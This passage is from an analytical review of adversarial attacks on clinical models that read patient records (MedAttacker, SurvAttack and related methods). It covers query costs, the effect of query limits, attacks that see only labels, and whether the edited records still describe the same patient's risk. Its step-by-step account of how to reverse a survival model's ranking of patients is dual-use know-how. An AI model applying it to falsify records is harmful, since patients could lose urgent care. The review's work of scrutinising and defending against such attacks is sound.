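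Choosing the best substitute matters most, as it did in the tests on text. Without it, MedAttacker's success rate falls slightly below RL-Attack's 18.78% on the same patients. This is also the part that MedAttacker shares with PWWS. The starting probabilities, which the researchers present as their way of using the order of a patient's visits, account for successful attacks on only about 16 of the 1,848 patients.

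The experiment includes no version of MedAttacker that draws edits repeatedly without updating the probabilities, so it can't show whether the learning helps or whether MedAttacker does well only because it makes many attempts. This comparison would be easy to run and would reveal more about the method than testing on another dataset.

The attack succeeded more often when it could make more edits or access more visits. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from 5 edits to 15, the success rate against HiTANet rose by about a third, from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at 5 edits but giving the attack access to 40 visits instead of 20 had a similar effect, raising the rate to 31.33%.

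The second result is somewhat ambiguous because the preprint describes the limit as the number of visits the attack can access, while the conference paper by Ye and colleagues describes it as the largest number of visits in a test patient's record. If Ye and colleagues shortened the records to fit the limit, the model also received more of each patient's history when the limit rose to 40. Part of the increase could then reflect a change in the model's predictions before the attack.

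### Comparison with an attack that sees inside the model

Ye and colleagues also ran the white-box attack LAVA against RETAIN. LAVA succeeded for 12.34% of the heart failure patients and 10.85% of the kidney patients, while MedAttacker, which sees only the scores, succeeded for 8.98% and 8.84%. On the dementia data, MedAttacker did better, with 14.68% against LAVA's 11.39%.

The researchers suggest that the dementia dataset was too small to train RETAIN well, which made its gradients misleading. But that dataset has 9,540 patients, only 15% fewer than the kidney dataset, where LAVA won. A simpler explanation is that LAVA also tries to keep its edits from being noticed, which can mean rejecting the most effective ones. PWWS also beat LAVA on the dementia data, with 14.26%, so the result isn't specific to MedAttacker.

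LAVA's rates are also a poor estimate of the best an attacker with full access could do. The paper doesn't say whether LAVA had to choose from the same ten substitutes, and a white-box attack that ignored concealment might succeed more often.

### How many queries each search needs

Ye and colleagues don't report how many times each attack queried the model, but their settings allow an estimate for heart failure. The estimate assumes that the attack can reach 20 visits with 85 codes in all, with ten substitutes for each code and a budget of five edits. The number of episodes is less certain because the paper sets "the hyperparameter l" to 500 without defining it. Most plausibly, it means that MedAttacker runs up to 500 episodes for each patient.

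| Search | Calculation | Queries per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency ranking | 1 + 85 + 5 × 10 | 136 |
| PWWS | 1 + 85 + 850 + 4 | 940 |
| Full greedy search | 1 + 850 + 840 + 830 + 820 + 810 | 4,151 |
| MedAttacker, one episode | 1 + 20 + 85 + 5 × 10 | 156 |
| MedAttacker, 500 episodes | 1 + 20 + 85 + 500 × 5 × 10 | 25,106 |

The 1 in each row is the query for the original record, and the 85 are for the saliency scores. PWWS tests all 850 swaps once and then needs up to four more queries as it combines them. MedAttacker needs 20 queries for the contribution scores, then up to 50 per episode. It uses fewer queries when it succeeds in an early episode, so the largest figure applies mainly to patients for whom it fails, who are the majority. Every episode begins with a swap in the same original record, and there are only 850 such swaps, so an attacker could avoid about 4,000 of the queries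 in the largest figure by storing earlier results.

If the 500 does refer to episodes, MedAttacker could use nearly 27 times as many queries as PWWS to gain between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would then be weak evidence of which search is better, since almost any search improves with more attempts. It would have been useful to test full greedy search too, which would need about a sixth as many queries as a complete MedAttacker attack and beat PWWS by 2.5% on average in Yoo and colleagues' tests on text.

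The removal experiment has the same problem. Choosing the best substitute takes ten queries per edit, while drawing one at random takes only one. With the same number of queries, the version with random substitutes could have run about ten times as many episodes, which might have eliminated part of its 5-point loss.

The multi-armed bandit search mentioned earlier learns from trials more cheaply. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, treat each feature of the input as a slot machine with an unknown payout. Their search repeatedly changes the feature with the highest value of

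μ + √(α·σ²·log t / n) + (log t) / n

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the gains from changing that feature so far, n is the number of times the search has changed it, t is the total number of trials, and this α controls how much the search explores. The last two terms are large for features with few trials, so the search keeps testing those while it concentrates on the ones that have worked. Bao and colleagues report that their attack is three to ten times as efficient as earlier ones. But it uses gradients to shortlist features, so an outsider would have to use something like saliency scores instead, which take 85 queries for each new ranking.

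### What a query limit would change

In 2020, Zang and colleagues paid about $0.20 per 100 queries to attack a commercial text service, and each query took about a second. At those rates, PWWS would cost about $2 and take about 16 minutes per patient, and 500 episodes of MedAttacker would cost about $50 and take about seven hours. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) puts the usual cost of one successful text attack at $0.50 to $1. These prices are unlikely to deter anyone with a reason to target a particular patient.

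A limit on queries could be a bigger obstacle. *TextHacker* (2022), another paper on text attacks, points out that a model's owner can refuse access to someone who sends too many queries in a short time. A clinical service has little reason to score thousands of slightly different versions of one patient's record in an afternoon.

If a hospital allowed 500 queries per patient, a saliency ranking would fit easily within the limit, but PWWS could not finish its measurements and MedAttacker could run only seven full episodes. With a limit of 100, even a saliency ranking would leave only 14 queries after scoring the codes, enough to test the substitutes for one code.

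Tests on text show that query limits can greatly reduce an attack's success. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, a greedy attack that uses a word ranking, on film reviews averaging 215 words. It succeeded on 75% of the reviews with 1,000 queries each, but on 40% with 400. On short reviews of about 20 words, the rate fell from 73% with 150 queries to 14% with 50. When queries are very scarce, a ranking may not be worth the queries it uses. Yoo and colleagues found that a random order did better than a ranking by deletion at the smallest query limits, because it started changing words at once.

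### What happens if the model returns only a label

If the attacker saw only labels, nearly every code would have a saliency score of zero. MedAttacker would have no basis for choosing between substitutes and would get no reward until it succeeded. PWWS has the same problem, and Zang and colleagues state that it can't be adapted to label-only output. Rounding the scores would have a similar but milder effect. With scores rounded to one decimal place, the invented patient's score of 0.70 would stay at 0.7 after only one of the two swaps that together flip the prediction, whichever the attacker tried.

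Zang and colleagues adapted their own attack by giving every failed swap the same penalty and taking the starting probabilities from an attack on a stand-in model whose scores they could see. Using a stand-in relies on the fact that different models tend to share weak points. Someone attacking a clinical model this way would need enough patient records to train the stand-in.

LBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues, needs no stand-in and works in the other direction. It first swaps words at random until the label flips, however many swaps that takes, then restores original words wherever the label stays wrong. Next, it tries new combinations at the positions that are still changed. It counts how often a change at each position has produced a wrong label, and uses those counts to help decide which combinations to query.

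With a limit of 400 queries per text, this method succeeded on 87% of the 215-word film reviews, more than twice TextFooler's rate under the same limit, and changed 4.2% of the words. On news items of about 43 words, it succeeded on 78% with 100 queries each but changed 14.3% of the words. In a record with 85 codes, those percentages would mean about four and twelve edits, so the method might exceed a budget of five.

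A more basic difficulty is that LBA must start from an altered record that the model labels wrongly. Random synonym swaps produce a wrong label for most texts, but swapping codes within a diagnosis category may not do so for most patients. MedAttacker changed the prediction for fewer than a third of the heart failure patients, even though it could see scores and make up to 15 edits. LBA could swap far more codes at first, since only the final record has to stay within the edit limit, but if the label still didn't change, the attack would have nothing to refine.

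## How can an attack reverse the ranking of patients by urgency?

Unlike a yes-or-no prediction, a survival model can help a hospital decide which of two high-risk patients to treat first, because it estimates how long each has until an event. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues designed SurvAttack to disrupt the order in which such models rank patients. They warn that a critically ill patient could lose an intensive-care bed to someone less urgent. In their experiment, published in December 2024, four survival models ranked between 62% and 71% of comparable patient pairs correctly before the attack, and only 6% to 8% afterwards. But SurvAttack used the patients' actual outcomes, which a real attacker would seldom know.

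### What a survival model predicts

For each patient, a survival model estimates a survival curve, S(t), which is the chance that an event has not happened by time t. The event can be something other than death, and in this experiment it was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. Suppose the model puts a patient's chance of having avoided the injury at 90% after one day, 70% after two, 40% after three and zero after that. The predicted time to injury, which SurvAttack is designed to change, is the sum of these chances, 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0 days.

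Most patients go home without a kidney injury, so nobody knows when they would have developed one. Researchers call these patients "censored" and patients with a recorded event "observed". Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, advises against leaving censored patients out of the data, because something about them may explain why they had no event. Censored patients also provide partial information. One who went home on day 7, for example, had no kidney injury in the first seven days.

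### How the c-index scores a ranking

Here are four invented patients and a model's predictions for them:

| Patient | What happened | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Kidney injury on day 2 | 3.0 days |
| B | Went home on day 3 | 6.0 days |
| C | Kidney injury on day 5 | 5.0 days |
| D | Went home on day 7 | 4.5 days |

Only four of the six possible pairs of patients are comparable. A's injury came on day 2, while the other three were still in hospital without one, so A should rank as more urgent than B, C and D. C's injury came on day 5, when D was still free of injury, so C should rank above D. B and C are not comparable, because B left on day 3 and might have developed an injury before or after day 5. B and D are not comparable either, because neither had an injury.

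The model correctly gives A a shorter time than B, C and D, but it wrongly gives C a longer time than D. Three of the four comparable pairs are right, so the c-index is 0.75. In general,

c-index = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / comparable pairs

Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a model that gets every comparable pair wrong scores 0.

The c-index does not measure how accurate the predicted times are. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model that predicted double every patient's real time would still rank everyone correctly. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and real times among observed patients.

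Censoring can bias the c-index too, because the comparable pairs may not represent all pairs. The bias is hard to correct when censoring is related to the patients' health in ways the data don't record. That is likely here, since doctors tend to send home patients who are getting better. Every c-index in the experiment may therefore be somewhat inaccurate, but this is very unlikely to explain a fall from 0.71 to 0.08.

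### Which codes SurvAttack can use

To find codes to add or substitute, SurvAttack starts from a code c that is already in the record and looks at its siblings in the ICD or ATC tree. It keeps a sibling s only if

Pr(s | c) > 0.75

More than three quarters of the records with c must therefore also contain s. This rule is meant to exclude siblings that contradict each other, such as the codes for a closed and an open fracture of the neck of the femur (820.8 and 820.9).

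A threshold of 0.75 is hard to meet, and the paper doesn't report how many codes have a sibling that meets it. Its one worked example, the swap of N05CA for N05CD, doesn't clarify this, because the probability the paper quotes for it belongs to a different pair, C09DA and C09DX, which are codes for blood pressure drugs.

### How it measures similarity

To apply the similarity limit that replaces an edit budget, SurvAttack uses a neural network called an encoder, which converts a record into a list of numbers, its embedding. If E is the embedding of the original record and E′ that of the edited one, then

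similarity = (E · E′) / (‖E‖ × ‖E′‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The attack requires a value of at least 0.90, which allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees.

The encoder comes from a survival model trained to predict kidney injury, described in *Contrastive Learning of Temporal Distinctiveness for Survival Analysis in Electronic Health Records* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2023). For SurvAttack, the researchers removed the model's prediction layers and kept the rest. The encoder represents each code as a weighted average of its own vector and those of its ancestors in the tree, so related codes tend to have similar representations. It then combines the codes into visits and the visits into one embedding for the patient.

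### How it ranks the possible edits

The attack tests each removal and each addition on the original record and gives it a score:

h = ΔF × e^(λ × SI)

ΔF is the change in the predicted time, SI is the similarity after the edit, and λ sets how much similarity counts. To shorten the predicted time instead of lengthening it, the attack reverses the sign of every score. It then sorts the edits from the highest score to the lowest.

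In an invented example, edit X lengthens the predicted time by 0.50 days and leaves a similarity of 0.93, while edit Y lengthens it by 0.45 days and leaves a similarity of 0.99. With λ = 1, X scores 1.27 and Y scores 1.21, so X ranks first. With λ = 10, Y's extra similarity multiplies its score relative to X's by e^0.6, or 1.82, so Y ranks first. The choice of λ can therefore change which edit ranks first, but the paper doesn't give its value, so anyone who wants to reproduce the attack has to guess it.

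For each patient, the attack then works through the sorted list:

1. Compare the predicted time with a target time. If it is below the target, try to lengthen it. Otherwise, try to shorten it.
2. Take the next edit on the list.
3. If the edit is an addition, add the code and keep it if the predicted time moves in the right direction.
4. If the edit is a removal, try removing the code and also try replacing it with its best-scoring substitute. Keep whichever change moves the predicted time further in the right direction.
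5. If an addition or a replacement takes the similarity below 0.90, undo it and stop.
6. Stop when the predicted time passes the target. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If removing a code breaks the similarity limit, the attack can still continue, because replacing that code with a related one may raise the similarity again.

### How it reverses the order of a whole group

The 3,549 patients in the experiment form about 6.3 million pairs, far too many to attack one at a time. SurvAttack edits each patient's record only once and uses the target times to put the patients in the wrong order. The four invented patients show how:

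| Patient | What happened | Original prediction | After edits to B and D | After edits to A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kidney injury on day 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| B | Went home on day 3 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | Kidney injury on day 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| D | Went home on day 7 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **c-index** | | **0.75** | **0.25** | **0** |

The attack begins with the censored patients, B and D, and sets a target of zero for their predicted times. No edit can reach zero, so the attack shortens both times as far as the similarity limit allows. B and D now look more urgent than A and C, and A and C are the only pair still in the right order.

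The attack then changes the predicted times of the observed patients. Its target is now the longest predicted time among the censored patients, 2.5 days. It moves C's predicted time just above this, to 2.6 days, which becomes the new target, and then moves A's just above that. A had the earliest injury but now has the longest predicted time, and so looks the least urgent of the four.

This works only if the attack edits C before A. In the paper's description, however, the attack edits observed patients in ascending order of their real times, so A would come first. A would then move to 2.6 and C to 2.7, the correct order, and the c-index would stay at 0.25. The experiment's code presumably used descending order, since the c-index also fell in a test with only observed patients.

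### The experiment

The data came from 77,809 hospital patients, with five visits each, between 2009 and 2021. The paper does not name the hospital, but it is almost certainly the University of Kansas Medical Center. The 2023 paper used data from that hospital with the same dates, share of censored patients (84.1%) and average number of codes per patient (66.46).

The researchers trained the target models on 69,599 patients and attacked the records of 3,549 others, of whom 565 had a kidney injury and 2,984 were censored.

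The experiment covers fewer than four distinct designs because two of its four target models, CoxCC and DeepSurv, are closely related. Both multiply a baseline risk, which changes over time, by a factor that a neural network computes for each patient. They differ in training. DeepSurv compares each patient who has the event with everyone still at risk at that moment, while CoxCC uses a small random sample of those people, often just one. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel, 2019) introduced CoxCC's training method. The other two models, N-MTLR and DeepHit, divide time into intervals and estimate probabilities for each.

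These are the c-indexes for the full set of patients:

| Target model | No attack | Random edits to everyone | SurvAttack on censored patients only | SurvAttack on observed patients only | SurvAttack on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.7107 | 0.6405 | 0.3102 | 0.1489 | 0.0841 |
| DeepSurv | 0.6934 | 0.5636 | 0.2057 | 0.0889 | 0.0569 |
| N-MTLR | 0.6242 | 0.5613 | 0.2733 | 0.0588 | 0.0595 |
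| DeepHit | 0.6527 | 0.5169 | 0.1417 | 0.0688 | 0.0644 |

The published table seems to list the N-MTLR and DeepHit results in a different order from its column headings. As printed, it gives each model conflicting pre-attack scores for the same patients, which is impossible. The order used here removes the contradiction and gives N-MTLR a fall of 56.47 percentage points, which matches the paper's text.

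The predicted times also became less accurate. The mean absolute error rose from 1.83 to 3.93 for CoxCC, from 2.01 to 4.48 for DeepSurv, from 3.49 to 5.72 for N-MTLR and from 2.06 to 3.91 for DeepHit. The unit is probably days, as in the 2023 paper, whose models predicted over a window of only nine days.

Editing only the observed patients' records caused nearly all the damage, although these patients made up only 16% of the group. Most comparable pairs probably contain one observed and one censored patient, since there are up to 1.7 million such pairs and about 159,000 pairs of observed patients. An attacker can reverse a mixed pair by moving either patient in the ranking, so making the 565 observed patients look safe has much the same effect as making the 2,984 censored patients look urgent.

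### How much the choice of edits matters

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also adapted several text attacks to survival models. One of them, PWWS, came close to SurvAttack on three of the four models, reducing the c-index to 0.0980 for CoxCC, 0.0738 for DeepSurv and 0.0645 for DeepHit. SurvAttack was far better only on N-MTLR, where it reduced the c-index to 0.0595, compared with 0.3020 for PWWS.

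The reported overall c-index for N-MTLR after the TextBugger attack is 0.0111, even lower than after SurvAttack, but this may be a misprint. The c-index among observed patients alone was 0.4405 after the same attack, and pairs of those patients should have kept the overall figure higher.

The adapted attacks apparently used the same plan for the whole group, and only the random attack did not. If so, much of the collapse comes from knowing which patients to move in which direction, and less from how SurvAttack chooses codes.

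The results of the random edits support this. When the researchers randomly edited only the censored patients' records, all four models ranked patients better than before, with c-indexes between 0.70 and 0.79. Random edits to the observed patients' records made all four models' rankings worse. This is most likely because random edits tend to lengthen predicted times, which is correct for patients who never had an injury and wrong for those who did. The two effects partly cancel when every patient's record is edited, so random edits look fairly harmless in the table above.

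Random edits can damage the ranking when an attacker knows which patients to edit. Randomly editing only the observed patients, without searching for effective codes, cut DeepHit's c-index from 0.6527 to 0.3318 and DeepSurv's from 0.6934 to 0.4481. A fairer baseline for SurvAttack would make random edits and keep those that move each patient in the chosen direction.

### Where the edits fall

Averaged over the four models, the last of the five visits received 63.0% of the additions, 51.5% of the removals and 55.1% of the replacements. For drug codes, its share was about three quarters. (The paper gives 55.1% for drug replacements, but the other four visits account for only 25.7%, so the correct figure must be about 74%.) Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that the last visit has the most influence on the models' predictions.

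The last visit may also receive more edits because it contains more codes. In the paper's case study, it held 34 of the patient's 44 codes (77%) and received 7 of the 11 edits (64%). SurvAttack builds every edit from a code already in the visit, so a visit with more codes offers more possible edits. The number of edits per existing code would better show which visits the models are sensitive to.

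The case study also shows that a similarity limit can permit many edits. The attack made 11, removing two codes, replacing four and adding five, which is more than twice the budget of five edits in the main MedAttacker experiments. CoxCC's predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, while the patient's real time was 6.86. The similarity was still 0.96, well above the limit. High similarity does not establish that such edits leave the patient's real risk unchanged, especially as the code SurvAttack added most often was the one for a heart attack.

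### What the attacker has to know

SurvAttack shortens a patient's predicted time if the patient went home without a kidney injury, and it orders the other patients by when their injuries occurred. In a working hospital, nobody knows these outcomes when the model makes its prediction.

MedAttacker pushes each yes-or-no prediction to the other side of the threshold, regardless of the patient's real outcome. The researchers use that outcome only to decide whether the attack counts as a success.

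After the attack, CoxCC's c-index was 0.0841, so reversing its ranking would order about 92% of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the original model. Scrambling the model's ranking can't produce a better one, so the extra information must have come from the real outcomes, which the attack wrote into the records in reverse.

An attacker who knew only the model's predictions could try to reverse the model's ranking. A perfect reversal would make every correctly ordered pair wrong and every wrongly ordered pair correct, so CoxCC's c-index would fall to 1 − 0.7107, or about 0.29. DeepSurv's would fall to 0.31, DeepHit's to 0.35 and N-MTLR's to 0.38, all well below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. An attacker with some medical knowledge of the patients might lower the c-index further, but only by predicting outcomes better than the model does.

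Using real outcomes is a normal way to test a model's worst-case performance. Potter, Maxenti and Everett (2023) did this on ten public datasets in *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization*, using gradients to find small input changes that increased the model's error. One of their examples of a small change is a patient's weight going from 70 to 72 kg. Such a test can show how wrong a model could be, but it doesn't predict what an attacker would achieve.

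Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might know which patients are urgent from doctors' early judgments or from an earlier, accurate prediction. They compare this situation to a test in which every patient is observed. The results of that test are far less dramatic:

| Target model | c-index before | c-index after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.5485 | 0.4552 | 0.0933 |
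| DeepSurv | 0.5504 | 0.4126 | 0.1378 |
| N-MTLR | 0.5170 | 0.3926 | 0.1244 |
| DeepHit | 0.5589 | 0.4809 | 0.0780 |

Before the attack, the models often predicted correctly which patients would have a kidney injury, but they were barely better than guessing at whose would come first. The attack therefore had little accuracy to remove. A complete reversal of the ranking would still have lowered the c-index to zero, but the c-index stayed far above zero even when the attack used the real times.

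This is probably because the task is more constrained. When the group includes censored patients, the attack can do most of its damage by moving every patient to the wrong side of a single threshold. To reverse the order of observed patients, it has to score each one higher than the last, so the required score keeps rising until the permitted edits can't reach it.

Neither test shows what happens when an attacker edits only one patient's record, which is probably the most realistic threat. The c-index is a poor measure of such an attack because one patient belongs to at most 3,548 comparable pairs out of at least 159,000. Even moving that patient from the top of the list to the bottom would change the c-index by no more than about 0.02. The number of places the patient moved would be much more informative.

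### What else the attack needs

SurvAttack took about 18 seconds per patient on a powerful workstation, or nearly 18 hours for all 3,549 patients if it handled them one at a time. Against a hospital's online service, the number of queries could be a bigger problem than the running time. Testing the removal of each code in an average record takes about 67 queries, or roughly 238,000 for the whole group, before the attack tests any additions.

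SurvAttack is a black-box attack, but it still needs patient data. The co-occurrence rule requires a large collection of records, and the encoder requires records with known outcomes. Here, the encoder and the target models learned to predict the same condition, apparently from the same hospital's patients.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues dismiss attacks that rely on a stand-in model as resource-intensive and unrealistic, but their own encoder must also be trained on patient data. The encoder makes up most of a survival model for kidney injury, although the attack uses it only to measure similarity, not to predict how the target model will respond.

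An attacker who didn't care about the similarity limit could leave the encoder out. When the researchers removed similarity from the scoring formula, the c-index still fell to between 0.07 and 0.10 on all four models.

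## Does the edited record still describe the same patient?

SurvAttack added heart attack more often than any other diagnosis. A heart attack makes a kidney injury more likely, so a model that predicts an earlier injury after this edit may be working properly. The attack results are evidence of faulty models only if the edits left the patients' real risk roughly unchanged, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues measured whether that risk changed.

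### Edits that preserve risk and edits that change it

Write R(V) for the share of patients with record V who go on to have the event. An edit that turns V into V′ is risk-preserving if R(V′) is equal or very close to R(V), and risk-changing otherwise. The model's error is the gap between its score and the real risk, F(V) − R(V). Any change in the score therefore has two parts:

F(V′) − F(V) = [R(V′) − R(V)] + [error on V′ − error on V]

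Suppose a patient's score and real risk are both 0.70, and an edit lowers the score to 0.33. If patients with the edited record have a real risk of 0.60, then 0.10 of the drop is correct and 0.27 is error. If they have a real risk of 0.33, the whole drop is correct. The attack can count as a success in both cases, because the usual definition of success still uses the original record's outcome.

By that definition, even a perfect model could have an attack success rate above zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an edit that lowers the real risk from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction, as it should.

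The distinction matters less to a patient whose record someone has falsified. If someone deletes a heart attack from the record, the patient has still had it, so the risk score is now too low. But a cardiologist who relied on the same record would also underestimate the risk, so the hospital would have to protect the record, and a better model would not help.

If an edit does not change the patient's risk but greatly changes the model's prediction, the model has a fault. This fault can also cause harm without an attacker, for instance when two hospital coders choose different codes for the same condition.

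### Three swaps in a heart failure patient's record

The patient in the MedAttacker example has 23 codes in six visits, including codes for pneumonia, tobacco use, chest pain and high blood pressure. The attack replaced three of the codes (13%), and HiTANet's score for heart failure fell from 0.70 to 0.33.

| Visit | Original code | Replacement | Likely effect on heart failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
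| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission | Uncertain, possibly large |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, other neck syndromes | Little or none |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis | Probably small |

The alcohol swap removes a code for alcohol abuse, which in ICD-9 means harmful drinking by someone who is not physically dependent. *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 303.93* defines the replacement as dependence in remission, a worse disorder that the patient has overcome or is overcoming. Drinking can damage the heart, and CDC's *Alcohol-Related ICD Codes* lists one disease of the heart muscle, alcohol cardiomyopathy, as entirely due to alcohol. A model could reasonably lower its score for someone who has stopped drinking, or raise it for someone with a history of dependence.

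This swap also makes the record inconsistent. MedAttacker replaced 305.00 (alcohol abuse) in visit 2 but left it in visits 3 and 4, so the record now shows alcohol dependence in remission followed by two visits for alcohol abuse. A relapse could explain the drinking, but a coder would normally record a relapse with a dependence code.

Replacing back pain with neck pain is the edit that comes closest to preserving the patient's risk. Low back pain is still in visit 1, and many people have both complaints at different times.

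The lung codes are closely related. The insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2015) lists both under chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and it told doctors' offices to use 496 only when the record doesn't specify the type of COPD (Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, 2013). But 491.8 does not indicate obstructed airways, and ICD-9 has separate codes for chronic bronchitis with obstruction. The new code may therefore describe a somewhat milder illness.

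Ye and colleagues argue that the three original codes are closely related to heart failure and that the edited record "still looks reasonable by humans". Even if both claims are true, the edits could still change the patient's risk. In fact, the more closely a code is related to heart failure, the more likely it is that changing it will change the risk.

Still, it is hard to believe that these swaps would cut anyone's real risk by more than half, so much of the fall in the score is probably error. The paper doesn't report the score after each swap, which would show whether most of the fall came from the alcohol code or the neck pain. The three swaps can be combined in eight ways, and the scores with none and all of them are already known, so six more queries would answer this.

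One example is also little evidence about the other successful attacks. There were more than 400 against HiTANet in the heart failure data alone. A count of how often MedAttacker made each code substitution would have been more informative.

### Heart attacks in kidney patients' records

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues did publish such a count for SurvAttack. These are the diagnoses it added most often, averaged over the four target models:

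| Code | Diagnosis | Share of attacks that added it |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | Heart attack | 12.4% |
| 411 | Other acute heart disease from poor blood supply | 9.5% |
| 275 | Disorders of mineral metabolism | 6.8% |
| 251 | Other disorders of the pancreas's hormones, such as low blood sugar | 6.4% |
| 422 | Acute inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) | 5.5% |

Three of the five codes are for acute heart conditions. Between 12.4% and 27.4% of attacks added at least one of these three, depending on how often the same attack added more than one. The researchers cite evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. At that rate, a patient with a 10% risk would have a 26% risk after a heart attack, so a good model should respond strongly to the new code.

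SurvAttack pushes predictions in both directions, and a model's response can be correct in one direction and wrong in the other. If adding a heart attack code shortened the predicted time, the response was probably correct, but if it lengthened the time, the response was almost certainly wrong. The published shares combine both directions, so readers can't use them to tell correct responses from errors.

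Other edits raise the same problem. High blood pressure (401) was the second most frequently removed diagnosis, at 2.6% of attacks. Codes for the urinary and genital system were among the main targets. The researchers consider this reasonable because acute kidney injury belongs to that group. But the group also includes chronic kidney disease, a major risk factor for acute injury, so adding or removing that diagnosis would make the record describe a patient with a different real risk.

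The 11 edits in the SurvAttack example turned 44 codes into 47, of which 38 are original and nine are new. The attack replaced the only code in visit 1.

The paper identifies only one of the 11 edits, which replaces N05CA (barbiturates) with N05CD (benzodiazepines) in the last visit. Both are sedatives, and the change probably has little effect on the kidneys. Readers can't judge the other ten edits. If one of them added a code for a heart attack, a shorter predicted time could be correct.

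MedAttacker's results are therefore better evidence of model errors than SurvAttack's, although the effects on the models were smaller. A swap within a category can change a patient's risk, but usually by less than a new diagnosis of a heart attack does.

### What the plausibility checks measure

An edited record can be valid, meaning that a real patient could have it, and inconspicuous, meaning that a doctor who reads it notices nothing odd, without being risk-preserving, because it may describe someone at much higher or lower risk. Adding a heart attack to the record of a patient with severe heart disease is an example. The checks in the attack papers mostly concern validity and inconspicuousness.

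MedAttacker takes its substitute codes from categories that exist to simplify statistics, and many of these combine conditions with different outlooks. AHRQ, the US agency that publishes the categories, puts hepatitis A, which usually clears up by itself, in the same category as hepatitis C, which often becomes chronic. The category for abnormal heart rhythms includes both atrial fibrillation (427.31), a risk factor for heart failure, and palpitations (785.1), which are often harmless. Replacing the code for atrial fibrillation with the one for palpitations would satisfy MedAttacker's rule, but the edited record could describe a patient whose real risk is considerably lower.

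SurvAttack's co-occurrence rule is a poor test of whether one code can replace another. Codes for different stages or complications of a disease often appear together, even though each adds information about the patient. Codes with nearly the same meaning may rarely appear together, because a coder picks only one. For example, according to *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 496*, coders must not use 496 with any code from 491 to 493, so the co-occurrence rule would probably reject the swap of 496 for 491.8, one of the more faithful edits in the MedAttacker example.

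The rule makes more sense for additions, where it could at least keep out unlikely combinations. But the list of added codes suggests the program may have applied it backwards. Acute myocarditis is rare, so it is very unlikely to appear in more than three quarters of the records that contain some related code, yet SurvAttack added it in 5.5% of attacks.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have an abnormal heart rhythm and six have myocarditis, and five of those six also have the abnormal rhythm. Only 0.5% of patients with the abnormal rhythm have myocarditis, so the rule forbids adding myocarditis to the other 995 records. But 83% of patients with myocarditis have the abnormal rhythm, and a program that mistakenly used this probability instead would allow myocarditis to be added to all 995. The same mistake would explain the added codes for low blood sugar, which occurs mostly in diabetics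 but is never recorded for many of them.

The embedding similarity comes closer to measuring risk, because the encoder was trained to predict kidney injury and should give dissimilar embeddings to patients with different risks. Yet SurvAttack greatly changed the target models' predictions while the similarity stayed above 0.90. Either the target models were too sensitive to small changes or the encoder was not sensitive enough to important ones, and the experiment can't show which.

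Long records also make high similarity easy to reach. If the same cosine formula is applied directly to the codes, with a one for each code present in a visit, adding any single code to a record of 44 leaves a similarity of 0.99, whether the code is for a heart attack or a cold. Making all 11 edits in the example leaves a similarity of 0.84. The encoder's figure of 0.96 may be higher because replacing a code with a related one changes the encoder's output less, or because the encoder is insensitive to many changes. It would help to know the typical score for two unrelated patients. If it is 0.90, the limit excludes very little.

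Under an edit budget, adding a heart attack to a patient's record counts the same as moving the patient's pain from the back to the neck. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues criticized this weakness.

### Validity rules in later work

Some later work on other medical data uses explicit rules. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a program that chooses which health questions to ask people and then predicts whether they will die within four years. The model used 50 features from a US national health survey, such as age, body mass index (BMI), smoking and past diagnoses. The attacker had full access to the model's parameters.

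Liu wrote 247 rules that limit single values, require certain features to agree and exclude impossible combinations. After an attack, a program checks the record against the rules, changes any values that break them to permitted ones and checks again. If the edited record lists a man as pregnant, for example, the program resets the pregnancy value.

The six attack methods had average success rates between 33.06% and 64.70% across seven sizes of change, tested on people whom the model had classified correctly. The largest size could move a feature across its entire range. The smallest allowed a change of at most 5% of the range, or about three years of age, and success rates were between 18% and 37%. Such small changes are more likely to preserve the person's risk. However, most of the features are yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, and changing an answer such as whether someone has been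 diagnosed with diabetes by 5% doesn't produce a real answer. Liu doesn't describe rounding these values back to real answers.

Liu also reports a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible records. This means that 41 of 42 attack settings, each a combination of a method and a size of change, passed a first check on the limits for single values. Only 35 preserved the expected correlations between features, and 40 satisfied all the rules after automatic correction. These figures count settings, so they don't show how many individual records were plausible. It is also unclear how many of the 247 rules had any effect, because some of the example rules concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which are not among the 50 features.

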